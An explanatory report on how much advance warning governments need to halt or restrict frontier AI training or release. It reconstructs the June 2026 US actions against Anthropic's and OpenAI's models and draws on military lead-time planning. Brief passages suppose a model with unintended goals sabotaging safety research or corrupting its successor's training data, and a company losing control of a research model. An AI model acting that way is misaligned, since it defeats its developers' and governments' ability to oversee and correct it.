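# How much advance warning governments need to intervene in frontier AI training or release

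## What counts as enough warning

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far. Only a few companies build such models. A government may want to stop, delay or change the training or release of one, for instance because it could help users break into computer networks or make biological weapons. The United States intervened in this way in June 2026. To intervene, officials have to learn of the model, judge how dangerous it is, find a law that lets them act and carry out the order. Advance warning is the time they have to do this before intervening stops being useful.

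Until about 2024, governments often had no advance warning. Belfield (2025) recalled in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that they would first hear of a powerful new model from the company's own blog post. Belfield was as worried that governments caught by surprise would overreact clumsily as that they would act too slowly. Developers now let several governments see models earlier, mostly by choice. Whether this is early enough depends on what the government wants to prevent and how far along the model is.

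### Who is involved

The five main American developers, the companies that train the models, are Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. All five let the US government test models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department body, does the testing. Its official name recently changed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the new one. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a research organization within the Cabinet Office, tests leading systems before their public release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers of these bodies. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, since August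 2, 2026 the office can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

### From chips to public release

Before training a model, a developer buys or rents very large numbers of specialized chips, and the data centers that hold them need land and power. A government could block a chip sale at this stage. It could also make companies report large data centers and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, recommends. Acting this early is blunt because the same chips could serve many different models, and an official cannot tell from the order which ones they will serve.

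The next stage is pre-training, in which the chips process a vast amount of text, images and other examples to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A government that knew of the run could order the developer to halt it, or to meet conditions before continuing. Developers save copies of the weights during the run, so they would still have those copies after a halt.

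Under the 2025 proposal, developers would notify the government before a frontier training run. The proposal uses a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to identify risky runs. Few companies could manage a frontier run at the time, and those only once or twice a year, so the paperwork would be light. Belfield suggests that a useful notice might include the expected start and end dates, the computing power, the capability the developer expects, the location of the chips, and how many weeks testers will have with the resulting model. If companies consider some of this commercially sensitive, they could tell the government without making it public.

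Staff then refine the model through post-training. They train it further on selected examples, reward good answers, test it and repeat. A government could require safety tests at this point, or added safeguards, or an end to work on a particular dangerous skill. But post-training is harder to notice than pre-training because it needs much less computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use, so officials who watched only for giant training runs could miss a large increase in a model's capabilities.

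A developer's own staff may use a model internally before any customer sees it, and outsiders know little about this use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the sensitive jobs that such models do, including AI research, generating training data and maintaining the systems on which the developer trains its next model. A model with goals its developer did not intend could use this access to tamper with safety research or corrupt its successor's training data, even without being released. A government could stop a particular use, such as letting the model change training code without human review, or order better protection of the weights against theft. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit summaries every quarter, but Charnock and colleagues point out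 that it does not specify what information about that use they should disclose.

Some models then go to selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic said that because the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview had risen so sharply, it would not make the model generally available but would share it with a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's staff had had an early version since February 24. Anthropic offered a later model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, goes only to a small number of trusted partners. Before a model goes to partners, a government could ask for time to test it or for a say in choosing the partners. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*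 (2026), provides for both on a voluntary basis for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. It allows for up to 30 days of government access before the partners get theirs.

At public release, most of what a government can still do depends on who holds the weights. If the developer keeps them and customers use the model over the internet, a government can order the developer to restrict or withdraw it even after release, though it cannot undo harm that users have already done. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, and they cannot be "unreleased", as Wasil, Smith and colleagues put it in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026. CAISI assessed the model, according to NIST, and such an assessment may help defenders prepare, but no order could have recalled the copies. Theft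 has much the same effect as an open release, and it can happen at any stage once the weights exist.

### The timing test

An intervention's last useful moment is the latest time at which it can still achieve its purpose. For an order against an open-weight release, that is just before the developer posts the weights. Whether the government can act in time depends on four quantities.

- *Available time* runs from the first sign a government could observe to the last useful moment. The sign might be a chip order, a leaked test result or a formal notice.
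- *Detection delay* runs from that first observable sign to the moment the responsible officials know of it.
- *Response time* is what officials need, once they know, to assess the model, decide, obtain authority and carry out the intervention.
- *Margin* is time added for error, dispute and surprise.

An intervention is in time if:

available time ≥ detection delay + response time + margin

If the other figures are best guesses, a plan with no margin for error will come too late about half the time.

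Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparations for an open-weight release become visible 60 days before the upload. Officials take 20 days to hear of them and 35 days to respond, and they want a 10-day margin for delays. They need 65 days of warning, so they are 5 days short. They can still finish on day 55 if everything goes to plan, but a six-day delay, from a court hearing or a repeated test, would mean the upload happens before they finish.

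| Case | Available time | Detection delay | Response time | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 60 | 20 | 35 | 10 | 5 days short |
| Officials know 30 days earlier | 70 | 0 | 35 | 10 | 25 days to spare |
| Response 10 days faster | 60 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 5 days to spare |

In the middle row, officials learn of the release 70 days before it happens, 30 days earlier than in the original estimate. The sign they relied on in that estimate appears only 60 days before release, so even perfect monitoring of it would save only the 20 days of detection delay, leaving 15 days to spare. The other 10 days have to come from an earlier sign, and the simplest one is the developer telling the government.

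A notice period is how far in advance a developer is required, or agrees, to tell the government about a planned step such as release. When a developer gives notice, detection delay falls to about zero, so the notice period has to cover only response time plus margin. In the example, that is 45 days, so a 30-day period would leave the same officials 15 days short.

This holds only if the notice is accurate, reaches the people who can act on it, and is timed from the event the government wants to prevent. Suppose the government wants to keep a model from outside partners, who will receive it 30 days before the public does. A notice sent 45 days before public release then gives officials only 15 days to act.

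### Warning and readiness

Warning is information and readiness is the ability to use it, so a government can have plenty of one and little of the other. In the test, warning determines the available time and the detection delay, while readiness mainly shortens the response time.

Wasil and colleagues worked through three imagined emergencies, considering separately how the US government would detect the danger and what it could do about it. In one of them, a company hands much of its AI research to a model that it is losing the ability to control. Some employees are alarmed, but they do not know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously, so the government gets no warning. Once officials did detect the danger, Wasil and colleagues would have them halt the model's development, secure its weights and convene experts, all within 48 hours.

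That target comes from a scenario, and there is little reason to think an unprepared government could meet it. Officials would need to know already which agency gives the order and under what law. The paper therefore recommends written plans with agreed triggers, regular drills, a hotline whose staff can recognize an AI emergency, and a clear division of duties among agencies.

The United States currently seems better equipped to get early warning about a dangerous model than to act on it. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, some of them of unreleased systems, Tom's Hardware reported. Yet it receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November it had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Executive Order 14409 also disclaims any authority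 for mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. Officials might therefore see a dangerous model weeks before its release but spend much of that time looking for enough testers and a legal power they could use to intervene.

In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the Commission's AI Office has legal powers to follow up. The Commission says the office turns first to technical discussions with the developer. In an urgent case, any days spent on those discussions count toward response time. Britain's AI Security Institute describes its tests as an empirical basis for governments to decide "if, when and how to intervene", not as safety certificates. Someone else must still make that decision, so the estimate of how much warning is needed should include the time it takes.

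Early notice may give governments more time to respond and also reduce the time they need. If government testers know months ahead when a training run will end, they can keep staff free for it, and Belfield thinks this might speed up the evaluation. Drills and staff are less useful to a government that learns about a model only after its weights are online.

### Why one number cannot serve every intervention

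A fixed notice period written into law, such as 45 or 90 days, would not suit every case, because all four quantities change with the intervention. Governments may have months to order a halt to pre-training, because chips and data centers are hard to hide. An order against an open-weight release has to come before the weights are uploaded. If the model stays on the developer's servers, a late order is less valuable but still useful, because withdrawing the model a week after release prevents whatever harm users would have done from then on.

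Internal use is harder still, because a developer that began a risky use the day after submitting a quarterly summary might not have to report it for about three months. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the model goes from research assistant to far beyond the best human scientists in a few days to a few months. If that is even roughly right, detection delay alone could use up all the available time, and a notice period tied to public release would be irrelevant because the danger would come before release.

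The evidence available to officials also changes as a model nears release. Before pre-training ends, they have no finished model to test and must justify an order with forecasts. Just before release, they may have test results but very little time. According to a passage from the International AI Safety Report that appears in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. A government that will act only on test results from a finished model cannot count the months of pre-training as available time, however early it learned of the chips.

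## What happened when the US government intervened in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two companies' newest models within two weeks. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. By June 24 it had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Dates and times recorded by the companies and the press show how long most of the steps took. In the Anthropic case, the models were offline about a day after officials heard of a problem, but users waited almost three weeks to get Fable 5 back.

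### Before the launch of Fable 5

Officials had plenty of notice that Fable 5 was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked tasks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned June 9 release and that the government did not object. Anthropic also says it had explicit approval.

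Even so, some officials were uneasy. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over who could use the earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House first threatened export controls over this episode, although a source close to Anthropic said it cut off the South Korean company without any such threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was reportedly pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

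When officials turned to export controls on June 12, they had been considering them since about the start of the month. Any estimate that treats the June response as typical should allow for this head start.

### From the warning to the shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week, found a way past some of its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

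Reports differ on how the warning came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy happened to mention the problem on a call with the White House about something else, and officials sent him to Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If officials did ask, the two days it took them to learn of the weakness are some indication of how well they monitor new models, but if they didn't, they learned of it by luck and the same news could take weeks to reach them next time.

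On Friday morning Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met to discuss the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat.

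Anthropic did not take them down by the 2:30 deadline. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent part of the afternoon on three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the export controls. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

| Step | Start and end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Public release on June 9 to Jassy's warning on June 11 | At most 2 days |
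| Assess | Jassy's warning to the White House meeting on Friday morning | Less than a day |
| Decide | White House meeting to the 1 pm demand | A few hours |
| Order | 1 pm demand to the 5:21 pm letter | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| Comply | Letter to loss of access at about 10 pm | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Restore | June 12 to partial relief on June 26, the end of controls on June 30 and public return on July 1 | 14, 18 and 19 days |

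Officials were probably both assessing and deciding on Friday morning, so there is no clear line between those two steps. The timing of the last two steps before the shutdown is more certain, because Anthropic gave the letter's arrival time to the minute and more than one outlet reported the loss of access at about 10 pm.

This is faster than the 48 hours that Wasil and colleagues allowed in their imagined emergency, partly because officials already had a legal tool in mind that needed little drafting. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. The department therefore did not have to write a rule for the whole industry. Lawyers dispute whether export-control law supports such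 an order.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The letter required a license before Anthropic could provide either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere. Under the "deemed export" standard, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. The order therefore covered noncitizens working in American offices, including Anthropic's.

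Anthropic suspended access for all users, not just the people the order covered, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Checking passports at login would not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many requests reach a model through other companies' internal tools and automated agents, and a foreign employee may be behind any of them.

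Lutnick seems to have wanted a complete shutdown. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei called Lutnick back that night, having realized that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If a government really wanted to cut off only some users, the developer would need a way to tell them apart before the order arrived. Without one, the quick option is to switch the model off for everybody. Here that meant switching off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it.

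### Two accounts of the dispute

Officials say they tried persuasion first. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. Another official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Officials also complained that Amodei was hard to reach on Friday because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic's spokesperson called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes.

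Officials had concerns beyond Amazon's report. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Albergotti reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). If the main purpose was to gain time for this, the exact severity of the weakness mattered less, since any delay would have helped.

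Anthropic says it had very little to respond to, because the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and, on the day of the order, the company had only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. A spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers.

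Outside experts mostly took the company's side on the technical question. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter supporting it. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. The government has not published the NSA's check or any analysis of its own, so the weakness looks narrow on the evidence available. It is much harder to judge who was unreasonable on the Friday calls, because nearly everything known about them comes from anonymous participants.

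The trouble arose partly because the two sides had no common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Amodei spent his calls arguing that this one was minor, but he did not persuade Bessent and Cairncross. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker would need to use it and how easily others could find it. A scale agreed in advance might have let officials and the company argue about the evidence that Friday instead of in the weeks after, though it would not have settled whether to trust Anthropic.

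### Nineteen days to reopen access

Most of the technical assessment came after the order. By Sunday, June 14, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington, where they met officials almost daily. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, and the controls were still in place.

Anthropic then had to change the model's safeguards and convince several agencies that the change was enough. It trained a new classifier, a smaller automated system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the new classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. According to a US official, Anthropic at first wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem, but the NSA and CAISI found its changes insufficient and the company had to make more. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the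 old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the agencies wanted the specific gap closed however strong the other safeguards were.

The heads of various agencies then approved the changes one by one. The White House science office, the national cyber director and the Treasury's chief information officer had all joined the technical discussions, and one source said the government involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue. No one has published how many of the 18 days before the controls ended were spent on engineering, testing or waiting for approval. This makes response time harder to estimate, because more testers would shorten only some of those days.

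Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26. In a letter seen by Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), he allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time.

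Fable 5 stayed restricted for four more days, although it is the version with stronger safeguards. This is probably because officials could vet a hundred known organizations, but for a public model they had to be satisfied that the safeguards would hold against anyone. A government that wants to restore some access quickly may therefore do better to start with a list of users than to wait for a technical fix.

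The people involved were poor at predicting how long a resolution would take. On the weekend after the order, Sacks wrote that the issue "should be easily resolved". On June 18, Anthropic's head of international business was very confident that the models would be back in the coming days, but they took another 13 days to return. The official who said on June 12 that it would take a few weeks came closest. Estimates of response time based on participants' own forecasts probably need a generous margin.

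### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case went more quietly because officials acted before the launch. A source told Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic took its models offline on June 12, and the White House had seen what the new model could do. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners. The source said they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

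The exact date of the request is not public, but it came no later than Wednesday, June 24, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the limited launch, as The Information reported. Altman spoke the same day to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

The limited preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". OpenAI's account in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) was milder. The company said that it shared names and the government gave feedback, and that the list was due to grow the following week. Meanwhile, CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

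On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that no permission "is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

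| Step | Start and end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | OpenAI showed officials the model itself, starting before June 12 | Little or none |
| Assess | First previews to the reported green light on July 7 | More than 25 days |
| Decide | First previews to the request, made by June 24 | Not public |
| Order | None, since officials made a request | Not applicable |
| Comply | Request to the limited preview on June 26 | 2 days or more |
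| Restore | Limited preview to general release on July 9 | 13 days |

The request may have delayed OpenAI by less than the full 13 days, because the company was still looking for weaknesses in its safeguards and had planned two more weeks of human testing before general release. OpenAI still objected to the arrangement as a long-term default, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the arrangement keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

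Both models were restricted for about two weeks or more while agencies tested them, even though senior officials were paying close attention and company engineers were available. Two cases are too few to establish a minimum. But the second review was not much faster than the first, even though OpenAI had cooperated from the beginning and the government had a head start on the assessment. CAISI was also dealing with both companies in late June, which may have slowed one or both reviews.

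### Conditions that made both cases quick

Neither model was open-weight, so both developers could still end access after release. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, Jassy's warning would have reached Bessent two days too late, and responding within hours would have made no difference. For an open-weight model, the government would have needed to find the weakness during pre-launch testing, but it took part in that testing and the release still went ahead.

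Both companies also complied. Anthropic disagreed publicly but removed its models less than five hours after the letter arrived, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. OpenAI agreed to a delay that the government had requested but not ordered. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) attributes that delay to voluntary agreements and notes that Executive Order 14409 supplied no legal basis for the Anthropic directive. OpenAI may also have been more willing to agree because its main rival had just lost its two best models. If a developer refused to comply and went to court, or kept its model running, the government would need time to enforce its demand, and these two cases don't show how much.

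Officials did not halt a training run in either case, so the timings don't measure how long it would take to justify such an order or confirm that the chips had stopped. The interventions also left internal use largely unaffected. The Anthropic directive covered the company's foreign employees, but American employees could keep using both models.

The government could respond more slowly next time, even in a similar case. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chris Fall, the CAISI director who had joined the June talks with Anthropic, left in July after three months in the job. Unless Fall's colleagues wrote down how they tested the fixes and who had to approve them, the next team will have to work some of that out again while a model is offline or waiting for release.

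## How military planners and nuclear inspectors calculate lead times

Governments have little experience of timing interventions in AI, but military planners and nuclear inspectors have been estimating lead times for decades. Planners work out when they must start in order to have forces in place by a certain date, and inspectors work out how soon they must notice missing nuclear material for anyone to stop it being made into a bomb. Most of this is simple arithmetic. When the estimates have been wrong, it has often been because they left out the time leaders take to believe a warning and decide how to respond.

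### Working back from the date of need

US planners sending forces abroad work backward from the arrival date that the commander sets for each unit. A planning glossary from FAS (1995) defines this as the required delivery date. The date stays in the plan even if the unit will be late, so that planners can see the effect of the delay.

Planners then list everything that has to move, in order of priority, and give each item a route and transport. They call the list time-phased force and deployment data. They work out the latest day each unit can leave its base by subtracting the time for each leg of the journey from the arrival date. They work out the earliest day it can leave by starting from the day it is alerted and adding the time it needs to assemble, process its people and train. If the earliest day falls after the latest, the unit will arrive late, and the commander has to send another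 unit, find faster transport or change the plan.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brigade has to be in position on day 60.

| Step, working backward | Days needed | Must start by |
|---|---|---|
| Move from the arrival port to the position | 5 | Day 55 |
| Cross the sea | 18 | Day 37 |
| Travel to the departure port and load | 7 | Day 30 |
| Assemble, equip and train | 20 | Day 10 |
| Choose a course of action | 6 | Day 4 |
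| Assess the first reports | 3 | Day 1 |

The government has 59 days of work to do, so officials must start assessing reports by day 1. Nine of those days pass before the brigade hears anything.

Other tasks may not lengthen the total. Say diplomats need 15 days to get permission to use the arrival port, and the ships cannot sail without it. The diplomats can do this at any time between the alert on day 10 and the sailing on day 37, so finishing the talks in five days would not let the ships sail sooner. If the talks took 30 days, the ships would sail three days late. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another is called the critical path. It sets the shortest possible response time, so extra effort on other steps does not make the response faster.

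Real plans are messier because the steps affect one another. Under *JP 3-35*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for deployments, planners work on forces, supplies and transport in parallel and revisit them repeatedly, since planning the transport may reveal a need for more units. *JP 3-35* also warns that a plan with a transport schedule is not necessarily feasible, because the schedule may just be the best use of too few ships and aircraft.

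A deployment also needs approval. A regional commander who needs units sends a request to the Joint Staff, which checks it and gives it a priority. Coordinators look for available units, weigh the risks of sending them and send a recommendation to the Secretary of Defense. In a fast-moving crisis, the secretary can delegate the authority to deploy, and commanders can act on verbal orders, with written orders following as soon as practical. This saves days, but only if everyone knows beforehand who has the authority to give the orders.

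The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Manual for Time-Phased Force and Deployment Data (TPFDD) Development and Deployment Execution* (1994) divides a crisis into six phases: the situation develops, staff assess it, they draw up possible courses of action, leaders choose one, staff plan its execution, and the forces carry it out. Forces move only in the last phase. The manual's sample messages count transport time from C-day, the day deployment begins, so a plan in which a unit arrives 40 days after C-day excludes the time leaders take to set C-day. Anyone using the 40-day figure to estimate total response time would have to add the time taken by the earlier phases.

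### Turning readiness into days

The brigade's 20 days of assembly and training depend on how much its government spent on it years before. A unit with all its posts filled, working equipment and recent training can leave quickly, but an understaffed and poorly maintained one has to find people, repair vehicles and practice first. Armed forces summarize this as a readiness category, the number of days a unit needs after an alert before it can leave.

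NATO sorts the forces its members make available into three such categories. The troop numbers are the ones the alliance set in 2022, as reported by Euronews (2022).

| Tier | Days of readiness | Troops planned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–10 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 10–30 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 30–180 | 500,000 |

Most of these troops already existed but, according to Euronews, needed more investment, training and equipment before they could deploy so quickly. The extra money was therefore mainly to make them ready sooner. The categories also help the commander see which troops are available. Under the previous system, NATO's top commander could see clearly only the 40,000 or so troops on rotation in the NATO Response Force, according to the Egmont Institute's *The New Force Model*. A commander who has to phone around to find out which units are ready takes longer to respond than one with an up-to-date list.

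NATO counts readiness times from an alert. Its rapid-response force, the Allied Reaction Force, must be ready for its mission within ten days of one, according to the Bundeswehr's *NATO Allied Reaction Force*. For NATO's readiness tiers as a whole, the Atlantic Council takes "available" to mean ready to move, so travel time is extra. It also judged that the Baltic states, which have no tanks or airpower, would probably fall within a week of an attack. In that case, a force that was ready to move on day 10 would be too late, even if it had met its readiness target. NATO therefore keeps some forces in the area and has plans that assign others to particular regions.

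A readiness category is also reliable only if members can keep the promises behind it. In June 2024 a NATO official said that members' offers "comfortably exceed" the 300,000 troops wanted within 30 days, according to AFP's *NATO says over 300,000 troops now on high readiness* (2024). The Atlantic Council called the timelines extremely ambitious. They may both be right, since troops are easy to offer and only a large exercise or a war would show whether they could leave on time. The United States has since cut its pledges, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Europe to backfill as US trims NATO force pledges*. Officials expected few gaps as long as other members filled in, but any plan that used the old figures would need to be checked again.

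### Two governments that assumed ten years of warning

Keeping forces at ten days' notice costs money every year, so a government that expects a long warning can save a lot by letting them run down. In August 1919, nine months after the fighting stopped in the First World War, the British cabinet adopted what became known as the Ten Year Rule, the assumption that the empire would not be "engaged in any great war during the next ten years". Military spending fell from £692 million to £115 million within two years and began to grow again only in 1934–35, according to International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*. Much of the first cut would have come without the rule, as the wartime forces went home, and historians disagree about how much the rule held spending down later in the 1920s.

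The assumption that Britain would not fight a major war for ten years at first had an end date. In 1928 Winston Churchill, who as Chancellor of the Exchequer wanted to limit the armed services' budgets, decided that the government should renew it every year, so the date by which the services had to be ready never came closer. The assumption was correct until September 1929, ten years before Britain went to war with Germany. After that it was wrong by a little more each month, though nobody at the time could have known it.

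By the early 1930s the heads of the three services were complaining of serious shortages. Japan's attacks on Manchuria and Shanghai strengthened their case, and the cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932. But according to The Political Quarterly, the government then put off investing in rearmament, and the budget stayed low for about two more years. More than a quarter of the seven and a half years between the end of the rule and the war therefore passed before Britain increased spending. The Lowy Institute dates the end of the rule to November 1933 instead, quoting the historian Stephen Roskill's description of it as "quietly allowed to lapse". If it is unclear when the rule ended, ministry officials were probably also unsure when they were supposed to start preparing.

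The Lexington Institute's *The Ten Year Rule And Nuclear Negotiations With Iran* argues that British leaders were confident they would get enough warning and have the will to respond to it. They got years of warning but responded late.

Australian planners made the narrower assumption that they would have ten years' warning of a major conventional attack on the country, which let them keep a fairly small force and plan to enlarge it if a threat appeared. The Australian Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* (2020) said they could no longer count on this warning. The department still considered high-intensity war in the region a remote prospect, though less remote than before. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Speech* (2020), the defense minister said a review the year before had found that the country's security was deteriorating far faster than officials could have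 predicted four years earlier. An error that large over four years makes it hard for planners to promise ten years' warning.

It is hard to say how much money the assumption saved Australia. Planners had seen no plausible military threat to the country for about 50 years, according to RUSI's *Australia's Defence Strategic Update*, so governments might have spent little in any case. The cost of dropping the assumption is also hard to isolate. The government announced about A$270 billion of investment over ten years, including longer-range weapons and more secure supply chains, but it would have bought some new equipment anyway. The assumption mainly lost Australia time, because such weapons and supply chains take years to build and the country was now starting on them without knowing how many years it had.

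The Lowy Institute notes that Australia was much more explicit about the change than Britain had been. A public statement is better because every part of the government then knows its old plans are out of date. ASPI (2021), a Canberra defense institute, then assessed warning separately for cyber operations, Taiwan, Korea, the South Pacific and other possible crises, which makes more sense than replacing one ten-year figure with another.

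Assuming a warning time can be a reasonable way to save money, but the assumption needs an expiry date and an advance decision about which events would cancel it. The British cabinet had made neither provision by 1928, and from then on the armed services had to persuade the Treasury before they could start rearming.

### Warnings that leaders did not act on

Warning analysts choose those events by writing indicator lists. *Anticipating surprise* (Grabo, 2002) explains how to use them. It is a handbook by Cynthia Grabo, who was a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years, according to the author's note in *Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1987). In quiet times, analysts list what an adversary would have to do before attacking. For a land invasion, the list might include calling up reservists, moving ammunition forward and clearing hospital beds. During a crisis,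 they compare the list with what they see. Writing it early helps because analysts who are sure there will be no attack can explain away almost any single event, but it is harder to explain away half of a list they wrote themselves.

*Combating Surprise*, an article in the CIA's journal, proposes a similar technique based on past intelligence successes and failures. The analyst applies backward planning to someone else's plan, mapping the steps and conditions that must come before an event and looking for evidence of each.

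Some signs on such a list appear too late to be useful. In slides on indicator analysis for businesses, Jablonski (2019) ranks indicators partly by how long before the event they become visible, on a scale of 1 to 5. A level 1 indicator appears less than a week ahead, or only during the event. Levels 4 and 5 are usually the most valuable because they leave time to respond. How early a sign must appear depends on the response. For a government that needs 35 days to act, a sign that appears a week ahead is nearly worthless, even if it is completely reliable. The earliest signs tend to be the most ambiguous, so officials who wait for a clear one give up time to act in exchange for certainty.

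Governments may fail to act in time even when they receive a clear warning. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts examined cases including Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973. He found that the victims had often had warning, but their leaders either did not believe it or took too long to respond. Collecting more intelligence would not have solved that problem by itself.

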